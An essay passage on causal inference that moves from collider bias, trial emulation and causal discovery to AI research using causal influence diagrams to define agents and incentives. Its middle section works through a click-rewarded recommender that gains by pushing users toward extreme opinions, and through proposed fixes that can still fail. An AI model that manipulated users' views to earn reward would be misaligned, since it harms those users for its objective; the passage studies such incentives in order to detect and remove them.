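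In a newer count covering four leading medical journals, *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) found 72 graphs that researchers had used to choose variables for adjustment. For 50 of them, the articles didn't say what evidence supported the arrows. In 39 cases, the researchers adjusted for different variables from those their graph implied, sometimes because data on a confounder were missing. Deng and Du didn't examine whether this changed the results, but many of these graphs evidently influenced the analysis less than a reader would assume.

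Economists have been slower to use graphs. Most work with potential outcomes, and Imbens argued in his 2020 review that writers on graphs had offered few convincing applications to economic questions. Both traditions have won major prizes. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, and Angrist and Imbens shared half of the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for their methods of analysing causal relationships.

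### Why smokers' small babies survive more often

In the 1960s Jacob Yerushalmy found that among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked were less likely to die than those whose mothers didn't. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the pattern reversed above about 3,000 g, and smokers' babies died more often overall. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* recounts that such results raised doubts about whether smoking in pregnancy was harmful. It credits Hernández-Díaz and colleagues with the explanation, which is easy to see on a graph:

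smoking → low weight ← birth defect → death

smoking → death

"Birth defect" stands for any unmeasured cause of both low weight and death. Smoking and birth defects are independent among all babies but dependent among small ones, because low weight is a collider. If a small baby's mother didn't smoke, something else must have made the baby small, and that cause is often more dangerous than smoking.

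In these invented figures, a baby's weight has no effect of its own on survival, and every baby with a defect is small:

| Deaths | Non-smokers' babies | Smokers' babies |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with a defect | 40 of 200 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Small, no defect | 5 of 500 (1%) | 30 of 1,500 (2%) |
| All small babies | 45 of 700 (6.4%) | 80 of 1,700 (4.7%) |
| Normal weight | 95 of 9,500 (1%) | 170 of 8,500 (2%) |
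| All babies | 140 of 10,200 (1.4%) | 250 of 10,200 (2.5%) |

Smoking raises the death rate both for babies with a defect and for those without one. Yet smokers' small babies die less often than non-smokers' small babies, because fewer of them have a defect (12%, compared with 29%).

To find out whether smoking does any harm besides making babies small, researchers can compare babies of the same weight, but the graph shows that they must also adjust for whatever affects both weight and survival. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* points out that adjusting for every confounder of smoking and death isn't enough.

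So the graph shows that the lower death rate among smokers' small babies is no evidence that smoking protects them. But it doesn't prove that hidden causes produce all of the real pattern. If the defect in the example killed only 6% of non-smokers' affected babies and 7% of smokers', low weight would still be a collider, but smokers' small babies would die slightly more often than non-smokers'.

There is also a rival account. The death rates of twins and single babies cross in the same way, and so do those of several other groups. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* discusses the proposal to count deaths at each stage of pregnancy as a share of all fetuses still at risk, instead of as a share of the babies born at that stage. The curves then no longer cross. Researchers are still studying a similar paradox for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, as in *Does Adjusting for Causal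 Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*

The size of the bias matters in other cases too. In some studies, obese cancer patients live longer than thinner ones. Obesity and smoking both cause cancer, so cancer patients who aren't obese are more likely to smoke than those who are, which could explain the difference. But *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* reports a calculation by Sperrin and colleagues in which this bias was too small to explain the longer survival.

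### When adjusting for more variables adds bias

Birth weight comes after smoking, but graphs show that adjusting for a variable that precedes the treatment can also be a mistake. In *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, Shrier and Platt (2008) warn that the traditional practice of adjusting for "potential confounders" can introduce bias instead of removing it.

A common textbook example asks whether leaving school early causes diabetes. Childhood poverty makes people leave school early and also makes their mothers more likely to have diabetes. A gene that mothers share with their children causes diabetes in both:

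leaving school ← poverty → mother's diabetes ← gene → diabetes

The mother's diabetes is a collider, so the path through it is closed until someone adjusts for it. It looks like a confounder because it came first and is correlated with both schooling and diabetes.

Suppose that half of all families are poor, that half of all people carry the gene, and that the two are independent. A mother has diabetes if she is poor, carries the gene or both. All children from poor families leave school early, and no others do. Whatever their schooling, 20% of children with the gene get diabetes, as do 10% of those without it. Then 15% of both early leavers and other children get diabetes, which correctly suggests that schooling has no effect.

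Among people whose mothers had diabetes, half of those who left school early carry the gene, so 15% get diabetes. Those who stayed at school weren't poor, so their mothers' diabetes must have come from the gene, and 20% of them get diabetes. Leaving school early therefore appears to protect people in this group from diabetes.

Researchers can make the same mistake through their choice of whom to study, even if they adjust for nothing. *Bias in the association between advanced maternal age and stillbirth* describes studies that include only pregnancies lasting at least 20 weeks. Older mothers lose more pregnancies before then, as do mothers with certain unmeasured risks that also cause stillbirth. Leaving out the early losses therefore creates an association between a mother's age and those risks.

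### Job training

These examples show that graphs can expose errors in reasoning, but not that real studies get the right answers. To check whether they do, researchers compare the studies' estimates with the results of randomized trials.

The economist Robert LaLonde made the best-known early comparison in 1986. An American programme had given up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and drug addicts, chosen at random from a larger group. By LaLonde's estimate, the training raised the men's earnings in 1978 by $886. He then replaced the randomly chosen control group with people from two national surveys and tried to recover this figure using the statistical methods of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many suggested that the training had greatly reduced earnings (Imbens and Xu 2024, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*).

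The survey groups were very different from the trainees. In 1975 the men in the surveys earned about $14,000 or $19,000 on average, depending on the survey, compared with about $3,000 for the men in the trial.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed the data on a subset of the men whose earnings in 1974 were also available. They estimated each man's probability of being a trainee, given his background, and compared trainees only with people who had a similar probability. Their results were close to the trial's figure of $1,794 for this group.

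Imbens and Xu agree that modern methods give similar answers once the groups are comparable, but they doubt that those answers measure the effect of training. They recommend a placebo test, which applies a method to an outcome the treatment can't have affected. Training that began after 1975 can't have changed earnings in 1975, but the methods generally show such an effect when applied to LaLonde's data. Their agreement with the trial may therefore be partly luck. Imbens and Xu conclude that such methods can sometimes match an experiment.

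### Imitating drug trials with insurance records

One successful comparison could be a coincidence, so a project called RCT-DUPLICATE attempted comparisons for 32 drug trials. For each trial, the researchers designed a study of American insurance records that matched the trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the records allowed. If a trial had used a placebo, for instance, the researchers had to compare the drug with another drug, because doctors don't prescribe placebos. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) describes the method.

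The correlation between the results of the trials and their imitations was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely, though they decided what counted as "close" only afterwards.

Heyard and colleagues looked for what separated good matches from poor ones, using the 29 pairs with suitable data. Three differences explained most of the disagreement:

- The treatment started in hospital, which insurance claims don't record.
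- The trial made patients stop taking a drug they were already on, which wouldn't happen in ordinary care.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients outside trials often stop taking their drugs early.

On the measure Heyard and colleagues used, 1 means that the results differ no more than chance would explain. The pairs scored 1.9 before they allowed for the three differences and about 1.0 afterwards. They tried every combination of ten features on only 29 pairs, so the fit may look better than it is. Still, all three differences concern what the two studies were measuring, and none is a hidden confounder.

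A larger review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found weaker agreement. Across 106 pairs from 49 studies, the correlation between the imitations' results and the trials' was 0.58, or 0.83 among the 62 close imitations. In the main test of agreement, 79% of all pairs and 87% of the close imitations passed, compared with about 95% expected if the two studies in each pair had differed only by chance. On average the imitations were not much too optimistic or pessimistic, but a single one could still mislead a doctor who relied on it. In two of the poor matches, 98.8% of the patients in the records were men, compared with 66% in the trial.

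Even these figures may be too favourable, because all the researchers could have known the trial's result before they began. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered plan. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison by Hemkens and colleagues, which included only observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated how well treatments worked, but they weren't designed to imitate a particular trial, so poorer design may be part of the reason.

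### How much of the work good design does

Many economists and epidemiologists would say these results show the value of good design and owe little to causal graphs. Wang and colleagues cite a Swedish study of when kidney patients should start dialysis. When the researchers imitated a trial, they found almost no difference in deaths between early and late starters, as the trial had. Conventional analyses mishandled the time before treatment and reversed the result. Patients who start late have to survive until then, so counting deaths only from the start of treatment makes a late start look safer than it is.

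The imitations also used simpler methods than the front-door formula. In most of them, the researchers chose comparable patients and then matched or weighted them to account for measured confounders, which is a version of the adjustment formula. Imbens and Xu also emphasize design, meaning how people come to receive a treatment, over a complete model of how the data arose.

Defenders of graphs can reply that researchers have to know which designs are good. Adjusting for everything measured beforehand gives the wrong answer about schooling and diabetes, even though it sounds like careful design. A graph shows why, and also why it is a mistake to leave out patients who died before treatment.

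The reply is right about the theory, but the comparisons with trials don't show that drawing a graph improves a study. Wang and colleagues examined 21 features of the imitations and didn't include whether the researchers had drawn a graph. The comparisons do support the idea behind both frameworks, that if the causal assumptions are right, data from people who chose their own treatment can reveal what an experiment would have found.

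### Learning the graph from data

In all these studies people supplied the causal assumptions. Algorithms that try to learn the graph itself have a much weaker record.

Designers of causal discovery algorithms have usually tested them on simulated data, where the true graph is known. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists a few tests that are more realistic, such as those using data from a network of 11 proteins or from laboratory devices whose variables a computer can control. *CausalArena* (2026) ran recent algorithms on 13 real datasets with published graphs. It scored them by F1, which is 1 if an algorithm finds every arrow and adds no false ones. The best average score from observations alone was 0.39. On the seven datasets that included interventions, the best was 0.46. The algorithms that did best on simulated data did not do best on real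 data.

Genes ought to be a good subject for these methods, because biologists can now reduce the activity of one gene at a time in a great many cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested algorithms on data of this kind from two types of human cell, with more than 160,000 cells of each. Algorithms that used the interventions did no better than those that didn't, even though interventions can in theory rule out graphs that observations can't. The top-ranked method for one type of cell wasn't derived from any theory of causation, and the one for the other type relied on how much each gene's activity varied.

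Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, found much the same. With ten simulated genes and no measurement noise, the best causal algorithm scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure similar to F1. On real data from melanoma cells, the algorithms disagreed. When they were run on all 221 genes, no two of their graphs shared more than 5% of their arrows. The method that tended to score highest simply measured how much each gene's average activity changed when biologists disrupted another gene.

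That comparison is a little unfair to the causal algorithms. Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so the main tests score a method on how well it finds pairs of genes where disrupting one has a large effect on the other. The simple method looks for exactly those pairs, but it can't tell a direct effect from one that passes through a third gene. Still, the algorithms' disagreement with each other is a problem however they are scored.

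Company data gave a similar result. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, followed 2,901 American firms for 31 quarters and asked which corporate actions directly affect which items in their accounts. For a given action, the algorithms ranked an effect that experts had judged to be direct above another possible effect between 53% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Correlation with a time lag did so 82% of the time. However, the three experts agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct effects, and many of the actions were too rare for any method to detect a small effect.

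Learning a graph is harder than estimating one effect. A hospital comparing two operations needs a few assumptions, and surgeons can debate each one. A graph of 221 genes has 48,620 possible arrows, and an algorithm's wrong decision about independence may lead to others. Genes also regulate each other in loops, which many algorithms don't allow, and their common causes may be missing from the data.

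A poor graph could still help researchers decide what to test next, because testing every possible arrow in the laboratory would cost too much, as Chevalley and colleagues note. But measuring the average change has so far worked at least as well as most of the causal algorithms for finding pairs of genes with large effects.

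## Definitions of agency and incentives built on causal models

In the kidney-stone model, the doctors' choice of operation has an equation like any other variable, and nothing marks it as a choice they made for a reason. Some AI researchers have added decisions and goals to causal models to predict what a system will do when its designers reward it for a certain result. They use causal models to define incentives and agents, whereas Menzies and Price tried to define causes in terms of agents.

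### Decisions and utilities in a causal graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utilities, which the agent tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The decision has no equation until the agent supplies one, called a policy, which gives its choice for everything it might observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. With a policy in place, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as usual.

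Influence diagrams were originally an aid for people making decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems. They study four concepts for models with one decision, and prove a test on the graph for each:

| Concept | Meaning | The graph allows it if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better by observing X before deciding | X is not d-separated from the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
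| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | Arrows lead from X to the decision, after we delete the arrows from useless observations |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could also control X | Arrows lead from X to the utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision affects its utility by way of X | Arrows lead from the decision to X and on to the utility |

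An observation is useless if it is d-separated from the utility given the decision and the other observations. If a graph fails one of these tests, no model with that graph has the incentive. If it passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, but the one being studied may not. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, but gender has no effect on grades. The predictor therefore has a response incentive for race, even though race isn't one of its inputs. It has none for gender, which is an input. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive for race exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some students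 would have received different predictions if their race had been different. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the incentive. But race would still have value of information, so the predictor would use it if somebody later added it to the inputs.

### A system that recommends posts

Their other main example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on:

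posts → opinions → clicks

posts → clicks

Opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the graph allows an instrumental control incentive. With invented numbers, suppose that users start out moderate, and that a moderate user clicks 30 times a month and an extreme one 50 times. Balanced posts change nobody's opinions. Inflammatory posts make half of users extreme, but also put people off, which costs 4 clicks per user. The expected clicks are

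balanced: 30

inflammatory: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 − 4 = 36.

The system will choose inflammatory posts. We can test whether it benefits from their effect on users' opinions by keeping those posts but giving users the opinions they would have had after balanced ones. Clicks then fall from 36 to 30 − 4 = 26, so the system has an instrumental control incentive for opinions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to cause them. It now chooses balanced posts because their reward is higher, at 30 compared with 26.

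Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same. If moderate users clicked 4 more times on inflammatory posts instead of 4 fewer, the redesigned system would choose those posts and make half of its users extreme as a side effect. The definition deliberately excludes side effects. It also excludes things the agent would like to control but can't, such as the user's original opinions. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, criticized earlier definitions from 2019 for counting these.

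### What makes something an agent

These tests depend on the modeller marking the right variables as decisions, which can be hard. For example, some learning systems consist of a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show that a modeller whose diagram treats only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward, although it plainly is.

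"Discovering Agents" proposes a definition that an experimenter can test: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Under a definition based only on what a system actually does, the rock could wrongly count as an agent.

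Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up in the square it chose (X) with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. By going right, it gets the cheese with probability

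0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Changing the ice or the cheese changes the best choice:

| Chance of reaching the chosen square | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success by going right | Success by going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Arrows can run from one mechanism to another. Here they run from the mechanisms of X and U to the policy, because a mouse that learns of a change in either will behave differently. Autonomy, the early economists' assumption that one mechanism can change without changing the others, therefore fails wherever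 there is an agent.

### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

The procedure for finding agents has three steps:

1. Hold all the variables and mechanisms fixed except two. Vary one of the two and see whether the other changes. Repeating this for every pair gives all the arrows.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, run two more tests. Cut the first variable off from its effects, and see whether the second mechanism still responds. Then cut the second variable off from *its* effects, and see whether the response stops.
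3. If the response survives the first cut and stops after the second, mark the first variable as a utility and the second as a decision.

If we hand out the cheese no matter where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. The variable for getting the cheese has no effects to cut, so the mouse's response to the cheese passes the first test. If we then carry the mouse to a square regardless of what it chooses, it has no reason to respond to the cheese either. The procedure therefore marks U as the utility and D as the decision. The rock fails at the start because its size doesn't change when we widen the pipe.

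Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. Agents must know about each change of mechanism, choose optimally, and not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make a variable depend on its causes in any way. Agents must also have separate utilities, because the procedure treats a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent. The theorem shows that the procedure finds optimizing agents where they exist, but it gives weaker support to the definition itself, because it assumes that some of the variables are such agents' decisions.

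### Thermostats, retraining and the choice of variables

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a system trained by trial and error usually has a fixed policy once training ends and adapts only if somebody retrains it, so the training process is an agent and the finished system generally isn't.

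Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That is reasonable for a thermostat, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a finished system has goals of its own, because the answer depends on how long the experimenter waits and whether retraining is allowed in the meantime. A system that could read about the rewiring and respond sensibly would count as an agent even without retraining.

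The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a change of mechanism. The mouse can adapt if the cheese is moved for hundreds of trials, but not if it is moved once, after the mouse has chosen. The same issue undermines the proposed remedy for the recommender. Engineers might train the click predictor on records of users who had already seen the system's posts. Inflammatory posts get 36 clicks in these records, so the system chooses them, even though its diagram has no path from opinions to reward. If posts stopped changing opinions, inflammatory posts would get 26 clicks in new records, and the system would switch to balanced posts. The system therefore adapts to how people's opinions respond to posts, which is the mark of an agent trying to influence those opinions.

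Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictor must not include the effect of earlier posts, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. But the diagram is the same however engineers train the predictor. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the tests on graphs are reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of variables other than decisions.

Finally, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes, as causes do. Consider

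blueprint → thermometer → correct reading.

When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and the correct reading is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out the correct reading makes the thermometer the utility. These descriptions are compatible, since somebody designed a blueprint to get a thermometer and wanted a thermometer to get correct readings. But a researcher studying an unfamiliar system may not know which variables to include, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing variables that are too coarse or too fine may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

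*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines an agent as a mechanism that responds rationally to a utility function. The definition is explicitly relative to a particular utility function and standard of rationality. It is meant to work at different levels of detail, so that both a group and its members can count as agents.

### What an adaptable agent must know

For Kenton and colleagues, an agent adapts to changes in its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

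Their proof works by reading the model off the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and wins 1 point if it is right. It can't see the lamp or the switch, but we tell it how we have interfered with them. When somebody sets the switch to "up", the lamp is on with probability 0.8. We don't know this number, but we can find it:

1. Set the switch to "up". The agent bets "on".
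2. Now set the switch to "up" only with probability q, and otherwise force the lamp off. Tell the agent q, but not which of the two happened.
3. The lamp is on with probability 0.8q, so a perfect agent bets "on" only if 0.8q is at least 0.5, which means that q is at least 0.625.
4. Vary q, note that the agent changes its bet at 0.625, and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

If the same method gives 0.1 for a switch set to "down", we know that the switch affects the lamp. If the agent is imperfect, the model we calculate from its bets will be less accurate. For example, an agent that changed its bet at 0.65 would lose at most 0.04 points per bet on average, and we would calculate 0.77 instead of 0.8. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small losses, the error in the model is at most proportional to the loss. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to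 choose well after any such change.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect any other variable that its payoff depends on. This is true of a bet on a lamp, but not of steering a car.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The agent does well under every mixture of a large class of interventions on every variable in the environment. These can fix a variable's value, shift it or reverse it, without regard to the other variables.
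- We know the agent's utility function.

Even then there are exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average. The model covers only variables that affect the agent's utility.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and could recover the causal models from the decisions of simulated agents. This is good evidence that the algorithm works, but the environments were tiny. The test also can't show whether any practical system adapts as widely as the theorem requires.

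The claim that an agent "must have learned a causal model" means only that anyone who knew the agent's policy for every intervention could work out the model. The agent might store the policy as a huge table of bets and never calculate anything from a graph. A sceptic could add that an agent which responds correctly to every intervention has causal knowledge almost by definition. The result is still surprising because a single decision reveals how hidden variables affect each other. Richens and Everitt point out that an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is much weaker than a common summary of it, "every good controller of a system must be a model of it".

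If engineers retrain a system for each new environment, the theorem implies only that the training data from all the environments together contain the causal model, and no single trained system has to. So a training process could be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition without ever producing a system that contains a causal model of its environment.

### Later theorems

According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took a different approach, in which the environment's rules stay the same and the goals vary. Their agent sees the whole state of its environment and receives goals that consist of up to n steps. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.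 If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, we can calculate P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. For an agent with δ = 0.5 that can handle goals of 201 steps, the error is at most about 0.071. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, a robot that chooses "succeed more than 60 times in 100 tries" over "succeed at most 60 times" probably has a success rate above 60%.

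Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results need not reveal anything about these probabilities, because it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. In experiments, the models they extracted became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, even when the agents badly violated the theorem's assumption of competence.

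The model in this theorem is narrower than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts what the agent's own actions will do in each state, but it needn't include a causal graph of the variables that make up a state. An agent that can't touch a barometer could do well without knowing what would happen if somebody else pushed the needle down.

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that can rely only on its own past experience, so whatever it knows about its environment must be in its memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, instead of on every one, and allows it to choose at random. The agent's policy still approximately determines the effects of its actions, but it doesn't determine counterfactuals without further assumptions, a limit the 2024 theorem shares.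 This limit matters because Everitt and colleagues use counterfactuals to define response incentives and instrumental control incentives. If the graph recovered from an agent's decisions has no path of the right kind, we can rule out such an incentive, but if there is a path, the recovered model may not be enough to tell whether the incentive exists.

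## Whether the success with causation is a guide for a theory of agency

Some researchers want much more than tests for incentives. They hope for a theory of agency that is as clear as the theory of causal models and also covers agents that reason about themselves or have parts with conflicting goals. The success with causation is a reason for this hope, because researchers made much of the concept exact even though it was notoriously vague.

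### Deconfusion

In 2018 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, described the aim of its work as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". When he was ten, infinity confused him. He wondered what happens if 8 plus infinity is infinity and you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about this, but by the age of 20 he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had developed since then. Similarly, Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey his intuitions about electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell then expressed in three lines.

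Soares also lists calculus, mechanics and complex numbers, but not causation. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had used causation as an example in 2016. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes the passage. Yudkowsky expects any idea that helps to make AI safe to have a core that fits into three paragraphs, and he contrasts the simple core of causal models with the difficulty of Pearl's theorems about them. This description is fair, because replacing one equation is easy to explain and leads in a few lines to the adjustment formula, which was most of what the imitations of drug trials needed.

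In an online discussion, one commenter called the theory of Pearl, Rubin and others "a very correct" formalization of ordinary causation. He expected later work to improve on it as general relativity improved on Newton's theory. Another commenter suspected that Pearl's framework was unsatisfactory and asked for a defence of the claim. The comparison with Newton fits quantum causal models, since the older models still work for problems such as comparing kidney stone treatments, but it doesn't fit actual causation, which has no agreed definition to improve on. Causation is therefore a precedent for formalizing part of a concept.

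### What the theory would be for

MIRI's name for this research is "highly reliable agent designs". Rice and Manheim found that people defended it with four different arguments and often didn't make clear which one they meant:

| Argument | What the research would have to achieve | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Explain some ways AI can fail, such as flawed decision procedures | It may advance AI's abilities faster than its safety |
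| Deconfusion | Clarify concepts such as agency, with or without an exact theory | Too many steps separate a rough theory from a safe system |
| Precise specification | Let people build at least one advanced agent that they understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | Predict roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | The same |

They found nobody at MIRI who made the argument from prediction, though critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, does make it.

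The theory of causation has achieved some of these things in its own field. It cleared up Simpson's paradox, which is an example of deconfusion. An engineer who designs a circuit knows its equations and can predict what damage will do, which is like precise specification. The equivalent of the last argument would be finding the causal structure of any system, but algorithms have a weak record at that on real data.

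So the precedent gives the least support to the most ambitious argument, though that argument may matter most, because developers train neural networks by trial and error rather than designing them part by part. Soares hoped to avoid the problem by finding a different way to build AI, with transparency as a goal from the start.

### Momentum and fitness

According to Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced that phrase in September 2018 for the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove theorems about it, but biologists have no simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on its whole body and surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, though he now endorses something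 close to the view he criticized. According to the wiki, people in this debate don't agree on what they disagree about.

Fitness is a better precedent than it first appears. If half the bacteria in a dish carry a gene that makes them leave twice as many descendants as the others, two thirds of the next generation will carry it. The theory gives this exact result even though nobody can calculate the difference in fitness from the bacteria's chemistry. Causal models similarly give exact answers once somebody has supplied the graph.

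This doesn't answer an objection from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or technology on it. Shah doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be precise in this sense, and he thinks advanced AI is at least two levels above them.

Exact definitions are also risky because a researcher who finds a neat one may study it and stop asking whether it fits the concept. Granger's definition of causation is exact and easy to test, but it can miss a central bank's control of inflation. One safeguard is to formalize a concept separately for at least three very different uses and only then try to unify the results. Something like this happened with causation, where work on crop yields, guinea pigs and economic policy led to formalisms that turned out to be nearly equivalent. For agency, the uses might be predicting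 what a recommender system will do to its users, finding out whether a trained system has goals, and designing a program that can reason about itself. Researchers developed causal influence diagrams in response to problems like the first, and the diagrams don't address the last.

### What helped with causation

Researchers could measure causal effects without first defining "cause", so they could check their formulas against trials. No measurement of agency is this independent of a definition. Kenton and colleagues use experiments to find agents, but they derived the procedure from their definition of an agent, so it can't show that the definition is mistaken. A better test might be to identify a system's goal, put the system in an unfamiliar situation and see whether it still pursues that goal. Researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as pursuing it.

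Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to his work. He argues that powerful agents don't exist yet, and that researchers lack understanding rather than data. An anonymous commenter replied that humans and current AI models are already agents to some degree, so there is little reason to trust a theory about stronger agents if it doesn't explain anything about these. The history of causation supports the commenter, because trials had already given "causal effect" a concrete meaning before Pearl proved his theorems, even though he ran none himself.

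Causal methods also met an existing need, because doctors and economists had questions that correlations couldn't answer (although path analysis still had little influence for forty years). AI developers have similar questions, such as whether a recommender will learn to change people's opinions, but they can build the recommender without answering them. Soares argues more generally that developers could reach human-level AI without a model of intelligence, much as evolution produced human brains without one. Daniel Dewey, whom Rice and Manheim quote, also doubts that exact descriptions of ideal agents would be practical enough to apply. His example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which doesn't seem to have been applicable to real systems.

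Progress on causation came partly from asking a narrower question. The do-calculus derives what follows from a given graph and leaves aside what causes are. Everitt and colleagues did the same for agency when they asked which incentives are possible in a diagram with the decisions already marked. Surgeons can help draw a causal graph because they know that they see a stone before they operate, but hardly anyone has comparable knowledge of what goes on inside a large neural network. Whether such a network has goals is itself something researchers want to find out.

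Finally, researchers had time to formalize causation. Wright published his guinea-pig diagram in 1920, and the proofs that the do-calculus is complete came in 2006. Soares wrote in 2018 that haste was essential, because he expected advanced AI to cause a catastrophe if nobody understood it well enough first. On that view, a theory of agency that took another 86 years would come too late to be useful. But some concepts take much less time to formalize. David Hilbert asked in 1928 for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any statement in logic is provable, and by 1936 Church and Turing had defined computation and proved that no such procedure exists. Agent theorists can also start from causal models, which Wright and his successors had to invent.

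### The successes people remember

All the precedents on Soares's list are successes, which is partly why people remember them. The anonymous commenter under Altair's essay objects that people hear about the mathematics that turned out to be useful but not about the far larger amount that didn't. Altair offers the theory of computation as a model for his field, but computation may be one of the few concepts that were easy to formalize.

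Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments fail too. She thought the successes of abstract thinking, which include relativity, information theory and Turing machines, were valuable enough to justify the failures. The critic replied that such theories succeeded only because scientists later checked them against experiments.

Aysja's argument is a good reason to try, but we can't estimate the chance of success from it. For that, we would need a list of concepts that people had tried to formalize, drawn up without knowing how the attempts ended. The list would have to include knowledge, which philosophers had long defined as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. They have proposed many replacements since, and none has won general acceptance. Causation would count as a mixed result, since there is a widely used theory of causal effects but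 people are still searching for a definition of actual causes.

### A robot that has to model itself

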